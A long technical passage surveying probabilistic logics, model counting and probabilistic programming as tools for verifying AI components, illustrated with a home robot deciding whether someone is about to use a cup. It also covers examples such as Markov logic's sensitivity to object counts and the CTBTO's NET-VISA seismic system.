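α,β-CROWN could not settle some of the verification competition's questions about vision transformers, although each has a definite answer that follows from the network's weights. An engineer might still want to say that a counterexample is unlikely, and none of the logics so far gives this a good meaning. In Gaifman and Snir's framework, every true statement of arithmetic has probability 1 and every false one has probability 0, whether or not anyone has found a proof.

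*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), by Marcus Hutter and colleagues, addresses the more general question of what probabilities sentences should have, given the known probabilities of some other sentences. It builds on Gaifman's work and uses priors that are not dogmatic. Gaifman and Snir call a prior dogmatic if it gives probability 0 to sentences that could be true, because no evidence can then raise that probability.

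Suppose a robot believes that each cup is dishwasher-safe with probability 0.9, independently of the others. In an endless series of cups, the law "all cups are dishwasher-safe" then has probability 0, even after a million safe cups. If the robot instead starts by giving the law a probability of 0.1, and keeps its original assumption for the case where the law is false, 50 safe cups in a row raise the law's probability to about 0.96. Hutter and colleagues proved that probabilities can be assigned in a way that respects logic and can confirm every general law of this kind that might be true.

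Their theorem guarantees that such probabilities exist, but no program can compute them for a language that includes arithmetic. If a program could, it could also go through the sentences of arithmetic one by one, accepting either the sentence or its negation so that the probability of everything accepted so far stays above zero. At least one of the two always works, and the program could find it by computing the probabilities more and more precisely. The accepted sentences would form a consistent list that contains the axioms and, for every sentence of arithmetic, either that sentence or its negation. By Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, as J. Barkley Rosser strengthened it, no program can produce such a list. Gaifman and Snir had already proved a related trade-off in which less dogmatic probabilities need more complex definitions.

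In 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues asked whether a language could describe the probabilities of its own sentences. Tarski had shown that a language cannot describe the truth of its own sentences, because it would then contain one that amounts to "this sentence is false". Christiano and colleagues required that whenever a sentence's probability lies strictly between two fractions a and b, the statement that it does must have probability 1.

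Suppose the sentence G states that the probability of G is below one half. If that probability were below one half, the language would assign probability 1 to this fact, which is what G states, so G would have probability 1. If it were above one half, the language would assign probability 1 to that fact, which contradicts G, so G would have probability 0. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability of G is exactly one half. The language can assign probability 1 to the statement that this probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but not to the statement that it is below one half or to the negation of that statement. Christiano and colleagues proved that probabilities can be assigned to all sentences at once so that every true statement placing a probability strictly between two bounds has probability 1. Their proof gives no method for computing such an assignment, and the argument about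 lists of sentences shows that no method exists.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes probabilities that a program can compute, though they may be wrong for a while. The program works like a market that sets a price between 0 and 1 for sentences every day. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence turns out to be true. The main theorem is that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. It follows that the prices converge and obey the laws of probability in the limit. If a fast program can generate a series of provable statements, their prices approach 1, even when the proofs take far longer to find.

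The algorithm is much too slow for practical use because it has to search for prices that none of its simulated traders can exploit. The theorem also gives no bound on how long the price of a particular sentence will take to become reliable. An engineer with an open question about a network therefore could not use the algorithm to decide whether to ship the network.

### Actions and other people's beliefs

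Belle argues for keeping the full expressive power of first-order logic despite these costs. Most systems that combine logic, probability and learning work with a fixed, finite list of objects, and he considers their logic essentially propositional. Their designers want them to generalise to unforeseen cases, yet prove their properties only for finite models. Full first-order logic doesn't require such a list, and it can also express that one of two people smokes without fixing the probability for either. Belle notes that most current systems either forbid such statements or add assumptions that single out one distribution.

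Leaving the distribution open is useful for verification. If the designer knows only that Ana or Ben is about to use the blue cup, a proof from this statement holds however the probability is divided between them. φ can also give a range for a probability estimated from data, such as 0.6 to 0.9.

Belle's earlier survey, *Symbolic Logic meets Machine Learning* (2020), also argues that logic can describe how a learned component fits into a larger system. His example is a robot with a network that tells cats from dogs. A formula can require that the robot never trample on either animal, without defining cats or dogs in terms of pixels.

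The cup formula needs at least two extensions, to actions and to other people's beliefs. It cannot express that one event follows another, so it cannot describe how removing a cup changes what Ana can do next. In 1999 Bacchus, Halpern and Hector Levesque added probabilities to the situation calculus, a first-order logic in which every action leads from one situation to another. Their version allows for errors in the robot's sensors and motors. A designer could use it to state how likely the robot's hand is to close on the wrong cup, and what the robot should believe after its camera indicates that the table is empty.

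Beliefs about beliefs require a change to the worlds logic itself. Its formulas can already contain one w inside another, but this adds very little. As Speranski and Grefenshtein point out, the same distribution applies in every world, so a statement about the probability of a probability often reduces to a simpler one. For Ana to be unsure what Ben believes, his probabilities have to differ from world to world, and each person needs a separate w. The statement that Ana is fairly sure Ben thinks the blue cup is his could then be

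w_Ana(w_Ben(Owns(Ben, blue cup)) > 0.9) > 0.8,

where the subscripts name the people whose beliefs these are. Speranski and Grefenshtein consider the simpler case of one distribution that varies between worlds. Their proofs of undecidability still apply, and so do similar upper limits on the difficulty if the distributions stay discrete, meaning that countably many worlds carry all the probability. Letting beliefs vary in this way would therefore make validity no easier to settle, but not much harder either.

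## Restricted probabilistic logics that computers can reason with

Most practical systems that combine logic with probability avoid the undecidability of the full logic by restricting what can be expressed. They allow only a finite list of objects, fixed in advance, and only models that determine a single probability distribution. Every question then has one numerical answer, which a computer could find by going through all possible worlds. Three people and eight cups already give billions of worlds, and much of the research has therefore looked for ways to find the answer without going through them all.

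### Markov logic

A Markov logic network, which Matthew Richardson and Pedro Domingos described in 2006, is a list of formulas with weights. In ordinary logic, a single person with a hot-water bottle makes the rule "whoever boils water is about to use a cup" false. In Markov logic, a world that contains such a person is merely less likely than a similar world without one. The probability of a world is

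P(world) = exp(Σ wᵢnᵢ)/Z.

Here wᵢ is the weight of formula i, and nᵢ is the number of ways to fill in its variables that make it true in that world. Z is the sum of exp(Σ wᵢnᵢ) over all worlds, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Each true instance of a formula with weight w multiplies the weight of a world by e^w. *Symmetric Weighted First-Order Model Counting* (Beame, Gribkoff and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a rule that a woman's spouse is a man, with a factor of 3. A world in which the rule holds for N pairs of people has weight 3^N. Pairs who aren't married count too, because the rule is trivially true of them.

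Markov logic is convenient because any list of finite weights defines exactly one distribution. Inequalities between probabilities, as in Halpern's logic, can easily allow many distributions or none. But the distribution that Markov logic defines depends, sometimes absurdly, on how many objects there are.

Suppose the only formula is "P(x) and Q", with a weight w such that e^w = 2, where P(x) means that cup x is clean and Q means that Ana wants tea. With one cup there are four worlds. The world where the cup is clean and Ana wants tea has weight 2, and the other three have weight 1 each. The two worlds where she wants tea have a combined weight of 3 out of a total of 5, so Q has probability 0.60.

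With n cups, each cup multiplies the total weight of the worlds where Ana wants tea by 3, because it contributes 2 if it is clean and 1 if it is dirty. If she doesn't want tea, each cup contributes 1 either way, so the factor is 2. Therefore

P(Q) = 3^n/(3^n + 2^n).

With ten cups, this is 0.98. A robot that has not looked at any of the cups becomes almost certain that Ana wants tea, only because the cupboard holds ten cups instead of one. Russell writes that, in general, irrelevant objects can change a prediction by any amount, and weights trained with one number of objects do not carry over to another.

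A Bayesian network avoids this. To match the case with one cup, the network sets the probability that Ana wants tea to 0.6, and the probability that a cup is clean to 2/3 if she does and 1/2 if she doesn't. For a cup that nobody has looked at, the probabilities of "clean" and "dirty" add up to 1 whether or not she wants tea. Adding nine unobserved cups therefore leaves the probability that she wants tea at 0.6. A designer using Markov logic could add a second formula to cancel the effect, but its weight would have to change with the number of cups. An environment assumption fitted to homes with eight cups would make different predictions about people in a home with twelve.

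### Weighted model counting

Answering a question in most of these languages means calculating the probability of one formula, given a set of other formulas with weights. Gogate and Domingos (2016) define this task in *Probabilistic Theorem Proving*. Ordinary theorem proving is the special case in which all the given formulas are certain, and a conclusion follows from them exactly when its probability is 1.

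Gogate and Domingos reduce this task to weighted model counting. Each basic statement has one weight for being true and another for being false, and the weight of a world is the product of the weights that apply in it. The weighted count of a formula is the total weight of the worlds where it is true. A conditional probability is the ratio of two such counts.

In the earlier kettle example, the worlds where the kettle is on have a total weight of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. The worlds where the kettle is on and Ana is about to use the blue cup have a total weight of 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.2195. Dividing the second total by the first gives 65 per cent, as before.

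A counting program picks a statement, counts the worlds where it is true and those where it is false, and adds the two counts. When the remaining formulas fall into groups that share no statements, the program counts each group separately and multiplies the results, which saves a lot of work if the groups are small. In general, though, weighted model counting is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle, which is usually much harder than finding one.

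Many Markov logic systems therefore estimate probabilities by random sampling. Beame and colleagues point out that the theory behind the standard sampler, MC-SAT, assumes that solutions are drawn uniformly, but its implementations can't do this. They cite examples where estimates made without uniform sampling are highly inaccurate. A proof about the cup could not rely on such an estimate.

### ProbLog and networks that supply the facts

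ProbLog, which Luc De Raedt and colleagues introduced in 2007, adds probabilities to the programming language Prolog. A ProbLog program consists of facts, each true with its own probability independently of the others, and rules that always hold. For example, suppose Ana wants tea with probability 0.3 and water with probability 0.1, and the blue cup is clean with probability 0.8. The program has two rules: Ana is about to use the cup if it is clean and she wants tea, or if it is clean and she wants water.

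The first rule applies with probability 0.24 and the second with probability 0.08. Adding these gives 0.32, which is too high because it double-counts the cases where both rules apply. The right answer is 0.8 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.296. To avoid double counting, ProbLog turns the question into a weighted model count over finitely many propositions, as Belle explains, after removing any circular chains of rules. Adding a tenth cup doesn't change the probability that Ana wants tea, because the cup's probabilities of being clean and dirty add up to 1.

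In 2018 Robin Manhaeve and colleagues extended ProbLog to DeepProbLog, in which a trained neural network can supply the probabilities of facts. A standard test uses pairs of handwritten digits, with each pair labelled only with its sum. If the sum is 3, the digits must be 0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, or 3 and 0. The program multiplies the network's probabilities for the two digits in each case and adds the four products. Training adjusts the network to increase this total, so the network learns to recognise digits without labels for individual digits.

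A designer could train the home robot similarly, by labelling recordings only with whether the robot should have left the cup alone. The program would contain the rule that the robot leaves a cup alone if someone is about to use it, and the network would have to learn to recognise when someone is about to use a cup. But if people in the recordings always stand within a metre of the cups they want, the network could learn "within a metre" instead, because that fits the labels just as well. As with a specification network, a correct proof about the rule would not then stop the robot from taking the cup of someone who had gone to answer the door.

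### Treating similar objects together

Ten cups and one statement about Ana give 2,048 worlds. Because every cup behaves in the same way, the formula for n cups requires computing only two powers instead of going through the worlds one by one. Methods that reason about interchangeable objects as a group are called lifted inference.

Lifting also works when objects are related to each other. For example, applying the statement "some thirsty person knows someone who has tea" to ten people involves 10 facts about who is thirsty, 10 about who has tea and 100 about who knows whom, so there are 2^120 worlds, or about 10^36. Beame and colleagues give a formula for counting the worlds where such a statement is false. If k people are thirsty and m have tea, the statement is false when none of the k thirsty people knows any of the m people with tea. That settles km of the 100 facts about who knows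 whom and leaves 2^(100 − km) possibilities for the rest. The formula multiplies this number by the number of ways to choose the k people and the m people, then adds up the results for all 121 combinations of k and m.

Gogate and Domingos built a lifted version of their theorem prover and tested it on a small theory about which professors advise which students. With a fifth of the facts given as evidence, an earlier lifted method ran out of memory whenever there were more than 100 objects. The new prover solved every problem in less than 100 seconds. It requires a finite list of objects with one name each, and they left infinite domains for later work.

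Whether lifting is efficient depends mainly on how many variables a formula needs. If a formula has at most two variables, such as x and y, a computer can find its weighted count in time that grows polynomially with the number of objects. Beame and colleagues proved that some formulas with three variables are #P₁-hard. #P₁ is a class of counting problems whose only input is a size, here the number of objects. A polynomial-time method for one of these formulas would give one for every problem in the class, which researchers consider unlikely.

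The owner's requirement mentions only a person and a cup, so it can be written with two variables, whereas a rule such as "if x puts cup y out for z, then z is about to use y" has three. Later results let a designer say more while keeping the running time polynomial. *A Fast Model Counting Algorithm for Two-Variable Logic* (Sun, Klipfel and colleagues, 2026) proves that a designer can add statements about remainders, such as "everyone has an even number of cups". *Weighted First-Order Model Counting over Ordered Domains* (Tóth, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) studies orderings, such as people by age or events by time. A formula needs three variables to define an ordering, so the paper builds the ordering into the language instead. The table shows the current limit.

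| What formulas may contain | Time as the number of objects grows |
|---|---|
| Two variables | Polynomial |
| Two variables and exact numbers ("exactly three cups") | Polynomial |
| The same, with remainders ("an even number of cups") | Polynomial |
| Two variables, exact numbers and one ordering | Polynomial |
| The same, with "comes directly after" from a second ordering | Polynomial |
| Two variables and two full orderings | #P₁-hard for some formulas |
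| Three variables | #P₁-hard for some formulas |

An algorithm that runs in polynomial time can still be slow. Tóth and Kuželka (2024), in *Complexity of Weighted First-Order Model Counting in the Two-Variable Fragment*, describe the exponents as relatively high for most practical applications. Sun and colleagues' improved bound on the time needed to count the networks in which each of n people has exactly three friends is proportional to n^8, so twice as many people can take 256 times as long. For exactly ten friends, the bound is proportional to n^22.

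A more serious limitation for the robot is that the objects have to be interchangeable. The statement "x knows y" must have the same weight for every x and y. If each pair has its own weight, even the question about thirsty people becomes #P-hard. A manufacturer could use lifted inference to calculate what will happen in a typical home that nobody has observed. But once the robot has seen which cups Ana picks up and which she leaves for Ben, she is no longer interchangeable with other people. Beame and colleagues note that lifting can still handle a lot of evidence if the evidence has a simple structure, which roughly means that a few groups of objects are enough to describe it.

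### Are these languages propositional underneath?

Belle's criticism that such languages are essentially propositional is right about what they can express. When the list of objects is finite, "for all cups" is short for a list of cases. Any fixed first-order sentence then has a propositional translation whose length grows only polynomially with the number of objects. A long enough propositional model can therefore describe anything about a kitchen that Markov logic or ProbLog can.

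The criticism is less accurate about how computers reason with these languages. Lifted algorithms never write out the translation, and Sun and colleagues report that their program was orders of magnitude faster than the best propositional counters. They ran each test only once, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Belle himself accepts that relational notation makes models easier to write and sometimes speeds up inference.

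Some questions about infinitely many objects also reduce to propositional ones. *Implicitly Learning to Reason in First-Order Logic* (Belle and Juba, 2019) restricts the rules to "or" statements about all objects, with exceptions for particular named objects. Suppose every cup is clean or chipped, and every cup except the blue one is clean. To check whether the red cup must be clean, a program has to consider only the blue cup, the red cup and one arbitrary other, because the rules treat all the unnamed cups alike. This works even if there are infinitely many cups, but only for questions about named objects. Belle and Juba use the same idea for learning. If examples confirm a rule for the named objects and a few arbitrary others, a program can answer these questions as though it had learned the rule for all objects.

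For a kitchen, being restricted to a finite list of objects is therefore a minor limitation. Having to specify in advance which objects exist is a bigger one. For example, a language with a fixed list cannot directly express the question of whether two cameras have reported the same white cup or two different ones.

### When nobody knows what objects there are

An open-universe model, in which the number and identity of the objects are uncertain, can answer that question. Brian Milch, Russell and colleagues developed a language for such models called BLOG, short for Bayesian logic. A BLOG model describes how to generate a world at random. Number statements add objects to the world, and dependency statements determine their properties and relations.

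For the white cups, a number statement could specify one or two cups with equal probability. Dependency statements could give each cup a 0.1 probability of having a chipped handle, and have each camera independently pick one of the white cups at random and report it. Before anyone looks at the handles, the probability that both cameras have reported the same cup is 0.75. If both images show a chip, it rises to about 0.97, because two cups are unlikely to both be chipped. If only one image shows a chip, there must be two cups. Real images are less clear, so a fuller model would include the chance that a camera misses a chip.

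Every well-formed BLOG model defines exactly one distribution, as a Bayesian network does. Because the model generates objects separately from their properties, it also avoids the problem of irrelevant objects in Markov logic. But the number of worlds grows very quickly. Russell's example has up to three regions, each with up to four houses, and the only facts are earthquakes, burglaries and alarms, yet there are 317,680,374 possible worlds. If a number statement sets no upper limit on the number of objects, there are infinitely many worlds.

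BLOG estimates probabilities with a random walk among possible worlds. Each step can change a fact, add or remove an object, or change which object a name refers to. The program leaves out everything irrelevant to the question, so it can handle infinite worlds. Its estimates converge to the right answer under standard conditions, but nobody can say in general how long that takes. Russell calls this general method too slow and says that most real applications need an algorithm written for their particular model.

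The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) uses one such application to look for nuclear explosions. Its stations around the world record seismic waves, and its computers have to work out how many earthquakes and explosions caused them, where and when. About 90 per cent of the detections are false alarms. The NET-VISA system starts from a model of how events produce detections:

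- Events happen at random times, and 99.9 per cent of them are natural.
- Natural events tend to occur where earthquakes have occurred before, while explosions can be anywhere on Earth.
- The chance that a station detects a wave depends on the event's magnitude, depth and distance.
- The arrival time is the time of the event plus the travel time of the wave and a random error.

NET-VISA then searches for the history of events that best explains the detections. Of the 27,294 events between magnitude 3 and 4 in 2009, the CTBTO's existing software missed 27.4 per cent and NET-VISA missed 11.1 per cent, or about 4,400 fewer. Russell also reports that, judging by dense regional networks of stations, NET-VISA found up to 50 per cent more real events than the CTBTO's analysts included in their final lists. NET-VISA's estimated location for the North Korean nuclear test of February 2013 was 0.75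 kilometres from the tunnel entrance.

The CTBTO has used NET-VISA in its daily work since 15 January 2018 (Qorbani, Ali and colleagues, 2022). It runs alongside the older software, and analysts see only the NET-VISA events that the older software missed. Ali, Qorbani and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*, found that these additions increased the number of events in the analysts' bulletin by about 4.6 per cent. This is much less than the 2009 comparison might suggest, because the two figures measure different things. Analysts find many of the events that the older software misses, so NET-VISA can add to the bulletin only those that both would have overlooked.

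Le Bras, who works for the CTBTO, wrote that NET-VISA would replace the older software "if sufficient confidence is established". *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Miljanovic Tamarit, 2023) reports that the organisation was still developing NET-VISA in June 2023. All of these results come from comparing lists of events, so they are test evidence, not proof.

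NET-VISA still shows that a useful open-universe model can be short enough to read. Its main statements fit on half a page, and a seismologist can check each of them. A kitchen has far fewer objects than the Earth has earthquakes, but NET-VISA could be based on a century of research into how seismic waves travel, and there is no comparable theory of when people want tea.

### The probability that a trained network meets a requirement

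Weighted model counting deals with statements that are true or false, but a network computes with continuous numbers. Weighted model integration covers both by allowing the formula to contain linear inequalities as well as ordinary statements. Each consistent way of making these inequalities and statements true or false defines a region of possible values. The method integrates the probability density over each region where the formula holds, then adds the results.

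The small network y = relu(x) − relu(x − 0.5) from the discussion of verifiers is a simple example. Suppose y should be at least 0.3. A neural-network verifier would only report that this can fail, for instance at x = 0.1. If x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, integration gives the probability that the requirement holds. For x up to 0.5, y equals x, so the requirement holds from x = 0.3 to x = 0.5, which contributes 0.2. For larger x, y is always 0.5, which contributes another 0.5, for a total of 0.7. If larger values of x are more likely, with density 2x, the probability is 0.91.

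In *Towards a Unified Framework for Probabilistic Verification of AI Systems*, Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani propose a method for verifying whole systems. One formula describes what the system does, another describes the requirement, and a density describes the uncertainty in the system and its surroundings. The probability that the system meets the requirement is the integral of the density over the cases that satisfy both formulas, divided by its integral over the cases that satisfy the system formula.

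Fairness requirements fit this form. If a network approves 30 per cent of loan applicants from one group and 40 per cent of all others, the ratio is 0.75, which fails a rule that requires a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25. A second version of the rule compares only qualified applicants. Robustness can be expressed as the probability that a small random change to an input leaves the label unchanged. For safety, Morettin and colleagues describe a gate with a noisy camera, one network that recognises authorised people, another that estimates their distance, and a simple program that decides whether to unlock. Because a formula can describe every part, one can calculate how often the whole system opens for the wrong person.

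The framework also allows a requirement to include variables that the system cannot observe. For the home robot, Ana's intention could be such a variable. The owner's limit of 1 in 1,000 then applies to the ratio of two integrals. The first is over the cases where she is about to use the cup and the robot removes it, and the second is over all the cases where she is about to use it. The same image can come from two different intentions, but this is no longer a problem because the density can give each intention its own probability.

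The calculation is #P-hard, both because there can be a huge number of regions and because computing the volume of even one high-dimensional region is hard. Earlier counting-based methods had verified the fairness of small models, which Morettin and colleagues list as decision trees, support vector machines and shallow networks. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units and so could have up to 2 × 10^90 regions. A verifier can often rule out many regions at once with a rough bound, but calculating an exact probability means accounting for every region that a possible input can reach.

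Simulation is a strong competitor to exact integration when the density is easy to sample from. By the formula for held-out tests, 6,908 simulated occasions without a mistake would show with 99.9 per cent confidence that the robot meets the owner's limit in the simulated kitchen. Exact integration has a clearer advantage when the permitted failure rate is tiny. For a limit of one in a billion, a simulation would need about 6.9 billion occasions without a mistake, while the difficulty of the integral does not depend on the limit. Both methods require the designer to supply the joint distribution of what Ana intends and what the camera sees.

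## Probabilistic programs as a language for intuitive theories

A program that generates both what Ana wants and what the camera sees can supply such a distribution. A probabilistic program is an ordinary program that can also make random choices, and its user can condition it on observations. The program below describes Ana and the blue cup. The instruction flip(0.3) returns true with probability 0.3.

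```
wants_tea = flip(0.3)
reaches   = flip(0.8) if wants_tea else flip(0.1)
condition(reaches)
return wants_tea
```

The first two lines are a tiny theory of Ana. She wants tea with probability 0.3, and she reaches for the cup with probability 0.8 if she wants tea and 0.1 if she doesn't. The third line is the observation that she has reached for the cup, and the last line is the question. The probability that she wants tea and reaches is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the probability that she reaches without wanting tea is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The probability that she wants tea, given that she reached, is therefore 0.24/(0.24 + 0.07), or about 0.77.

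A computer can find this by running the first two lines a million times, throwing away the roughly 690,000 runs in which Ana doesn't reach, and counting how often she wants tea in the rest. This method, called rejection sampling, also works for much longer programs, although it may take far too long.

The best-known language for such models of people is Church, which Noah Goodman and colleagues published in 2008. It adds random choices to the ordinary programming language Scheme. In *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum define conditioning in Church as a function that runs the model, returns the result if it fits the observation, and otherwise calls itself again. They also state a theorem that such programs can represent every probability distribution whose probabilities a computer can calculate digit by digit.

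A program can simulate a coin that comes up true with probability 0.3 using only fair coin tosses. It generates a random binary number, one digit per toss, and compares each digit with the corresponding digit of 0.3, which is 0.01001… in binary. It stops at the first digit where the two numbers differ and returns "true" if the random number is smaller. This takes two tosses on average.

### Ancestors, guests and other minds

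A function in Church can call itself, and one of Goodman and colleagues' examples uses this to assign eye colours to people. With probability 0.1, the function picks blue or brown at random. Otherwise it calls itself to find the eye colour of one of the person's parents and copies that. It goes through ten people on average before it picks a colour, and nobody has to list the ancestors in advance. Church can also store the result of a random choice, so that Bob's eyes have the same colour each time the program refers to them.

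Functions that call themselves can also represent an unknown number of people. Suppose the program tosses a fair coin repeatedly, adding a guest for each "true" until the first "false", and each guest independently wants tea with probability 0.3. The expected number of guests is one. If the robot overhears that at least one guest wants tea, conditioning on this raises the expected number to about 2.5, because a larger party is more likely to include someone who wants tea. This is an open-universe model, like those in BLOG, but it needs only ordinary functions.

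To represent one agent reasoning about another, a programmer nests one conditional inference inside another. The inner inference describes how Ana chooses an action. It draws a possible action at random, works out what she believes the action would lead to, and keeps the action if she wants that outcome. The outer inference describes how the robot guesses her goal. It draws a possible goal, runs Ana's choice with it, and keeps the goal if the chosen action matches the one the camera recorded. A single Bayesian network cannot nest inferences like this.

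These nested programs are easy to get wrong. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in WebPPL, a JavaScript-based successor to Church. Zoe wants to meet Ali but doesn't know which bar he will choose. A plausible program gives extra weight to the runs in which they end up in the same bar, and WebPPL then reports that they are almost certain to meet. The extra weight was supposed to affect only Zoe's choice, but it also changes Ali's.

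The same mistake would be serious in a model of the home robot. Suppose Ana wants one of two cups, each with probability one half, and the robot removes one without knowing which she wants. It will be wrong half the time. Now suppose the designer represents the robot's good intentions by multiplying the weight of every run without a mistake by e^10. The program then gives a wrong removal a probability of 1 in 22,000. A flawless proof based on this program would show that the robot meets the owner's limit of 1 in 1,000.

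Chandra and colleagues use a language called memo, which keeps track of who chooses what and who knows what. In memo, Ana's attempt to avoid the cup that Ben will want looks like this:

```
Ana: thinks[ Ben: chooses(c in Cups, wpp=exp(liking(c))) ]
Ana: chooses(c in Cups, wpp=exp(E[0 if c == Ben.c else 3]))
```

"wpp" means "with probability proportional to", and E is the expected value given Ana's beliefs. If she thinks Ben will take the blue cup with probability 0.9, the blue cup is worth 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 to her and the red one 3 × 0.9 = 2.7, so she takes the red one with probability 0.92. If the programmer left out the E, Ana would be acting on knowledge of Ben's choice that she doesn't have, so memo won't run the program. According to Chandra and colleagues, even experienced programmers often make this kind of mistake in other languages.

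### What a program adds to a formula

A program can be easier to check than a formula because people can run it. For example, a designer who watches a simulated week in the kitchen may notice that nobody ever washes the dishes. Programs are also easy to extend, since a new function can use all the existing ones.

A program also contains causal structure, because some lines depend on others. A second program could define the same distribution as the first by determining first whether Ana reaches, with probability 0.31, and then whether she wants tea, with probability 0.77 if she reaches and 0.09 if she doesn't. If the robot locks the cup away, the designer can predict the effect by overriding the line about reaching and setting it to "false". Ana still wants tea with probability 0.3 in the first program, but the probability falls to 0.09 in the second, which wrongly implies that locking the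 cup away makes her less likely to want tea.

With the right causal order, a program can also answer questions about what would have happened if an event had been different. Goodman and colleagues condition the program on what did happen, change that event, and rerun everything that depends on it. In experiments with colliding balls, people's judgements about causes closely followed such calculations.

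This defines AboutToUse, which the formula for the cup requirement left undefined. Ana was about to use the cup if she reaches for it in a rerun where the robot leaves it alone. If the robot takes the cup before observing anything about her, she never reaches for it, but in the rerun she does with probability 0.31. So a robot no longer satisfies the requirement automatically by taking every cup it sees.

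The main disadvantage of a program, compared with a formula, is that it fixes a single distribution. A formula can state that Ana wants tea with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, which implies a probability between 0.67 and 0.84 after a reach. A program needs one number for the initial probability. The designer can make that number a random choice too, but then has to decide how likely each value is. Or the designer can leave the number as an input and prove the requirement for every value in the range, which requires a logic for reasoning about programs.

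A program can also fail to define a distribution. If it has a positive probability of running forever, the probabilities of its possible results add up to less than 1.

### How computers condition a program

Exact inference adds up the probabilities of all runs that fit the observations. The tea program has only four possible runs, but each additional coin toss can double that number, and if the number of guests has no upper limit, there are infinitely many runs.

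Rejection sampling avoids listing the runs, but it discards most of them if the observation is unlikely. Staton's *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning* gives the example of a poll in which 51 of 100 voters support a candidate. The program draws the candidate's true share of the vote, with all shares equally likely, then simulates 100 voters. The candidate wins in 58 per cent of the runs that match the poll. If the program compares only the totals, 1 run in 101 matches. If it compares each voter in order, the answer is the same but only about 1 run in 10^31 matches.

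Markov chain Monte Carlo methods, such as BLOG's random walk, instead start from one run that fits the observations and repeatedly change some of its random choices. In the long run, each explanation comes up in proportion to its probability, but this can take a very long time. Suppose the camera has recorded Ana switching the kettle on, either for tea or for a hot-water bottle. A sampler that changes one choice at a time can only move between these explanations through runs where she wants both or neither. If such runs are extremely unlikely, the sampler may never leave the first explanation it finds, even though its estimates look stable.

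Stan, a language for statistical analysis, uses a more efficient version that follows the slope of the probability density. This works well for models with many continuous quantities, but a discrete quantity, such as whether someone wants tea, has no slope to follow.

Sequential Monte Carlo runs many copies of a program. After each observation, it drops copies that fit badly and duplicates those that fit well. Staton shows an application by Alexander Lew and colleagues in which the random choices come from a language model. The program has to continue the words "The Fed says" without using any word of more than five letters. Blocking forbidden words as they appear leads to dead ends such as "30-yr fixed mortg". Sequential Monte Carlo can drop a copy that reaches such a dead end and continue a better one. The method fails when all the surviving copies descend from the same early run, because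 they then share its mistakes.

Variational inference looks for the closest match to the right distribution within a family of simpler ones. This can be fast, but the closest match may still be bad. Suppose Ana is about to use either the blue cup or the red one, but not both, and each is equally likely. A common choice of family treats the two cups as independent. The usual measure of closeness gives an infinite penalty to any approximation that allows an impossible case, which here means both cups or neither. This leaves only two approximations, one in which she will certainly use the blue cup and not the red one, and one in which the reverse is certain. Half the time, a robot that relied on either would remove the cup she wants.

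Newer languages make these methods more flexible. Pyro can train a neural network to propose the approximation, and Gen lets a programmer combine different methods for different parts of a model. These methods are hard to use in a proof about the cup because usually nobody knows how far a particular estimate is from the right answer. Rejection sampling is an exception, since its samples are independent and so the usual statistical bounds apply.

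### Conditional probabilities that no computer can find

In 2011 Nathanael Ackerman, Cameron Freer and Daniel Roy proved that some conditional probabilities are uncomputable even though a computer can easily run the model, so no inference method, however slow, can work for every model.

A simple program illustrates the idea. It draws a whole number n, with probability 1/2 for 1, 1/4 for 2 and so on, then produces an endless string of binary digits by tossing a fair coin. Meanwhile, it runs the nth program from a list of all computer programs. If that program halts at step k, digit k comes instead from a biased coin that gives 1 a third of the time. Producing the first thousand digits requires running the nth program for only a thousand steps, so the model is computable.

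Suppose someone observes the whole string and asks how likely n is to be 7. If program 7 halts at some step, the digit at that position multiplies the probability by 2/3 or 4/3, relative to that of a program known to run for ever. If program 7 never halts, the factor is 1. Anyone who could calculate these probabilities could therefore tell whether any given program halts, but Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

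The difficulty depends on observing infinitely many digits exactly. If the observation has positive probability, as any finite string of digits does here, the conditional probability is computable, because rejection sampling will eventually find matching runs. Ackerman and colleagues also showed that conditioning becomes computable when the measurement includes independent noise whose distribution is known and sufficiently smooth.

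A camera satisfies the first condition, since it produces a finite number of bits. The theorem is therefore no obstacle to a model of the kitchen. However, an image with a million pixels may be so unlikely under the model that rejection sampling would never find a match in practice.

### Table tennis and tug-of-war

The probabilistic language-of-thought hypothesis is Goodman and colleagues' proposal that human concepts are random functions in a language like Church. They support it with two experiments on table-tennis tournaments by Gerstenberg and Goodman. The Church program for these tournaments has four short definitions:

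- A player's strength comes from a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 3, and stays the same in every match.
- In each match a player is lazy with probability 0.1, and then plays at half strength.
- The strength of a team is the sum of what its players contribute.
- The stronger team wins.

None of these definitions specifies a particular player or number of players. If Bob and Mary beat another pair, the program's estimate of Bob's strength rises from 10 to about 11. If Bob and two teammates beat a team of six, the estimate rises to about 13.

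In the first experiment, 30 people saw 20 tournaments of three matches each and rated one player's strength on a slider. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.98 with the program's predictions. In the second, 20 people rated a player and then heard from a commentator that somebody had been lazy in a certain match. The correlation was 0.97, and the program needed no new definitions to account for the commentator's report. For individuals, the median correlations were 0.92 and 0.86.

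These results are impressive for such a short program, but the experimenters had told participants that each player's strength was fixed and that players had a 10 per cent chance of underperforming. The analysis also put each person's ratings and the program's predictions on a common scale before comparing them. The correlations therefore show that the ratings and predictions match on who is stronger and roughly by how much. They don't show that either would get an absolute probability right, which is what matters for a limit of 1 in 1,000.

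### Language models that write the program

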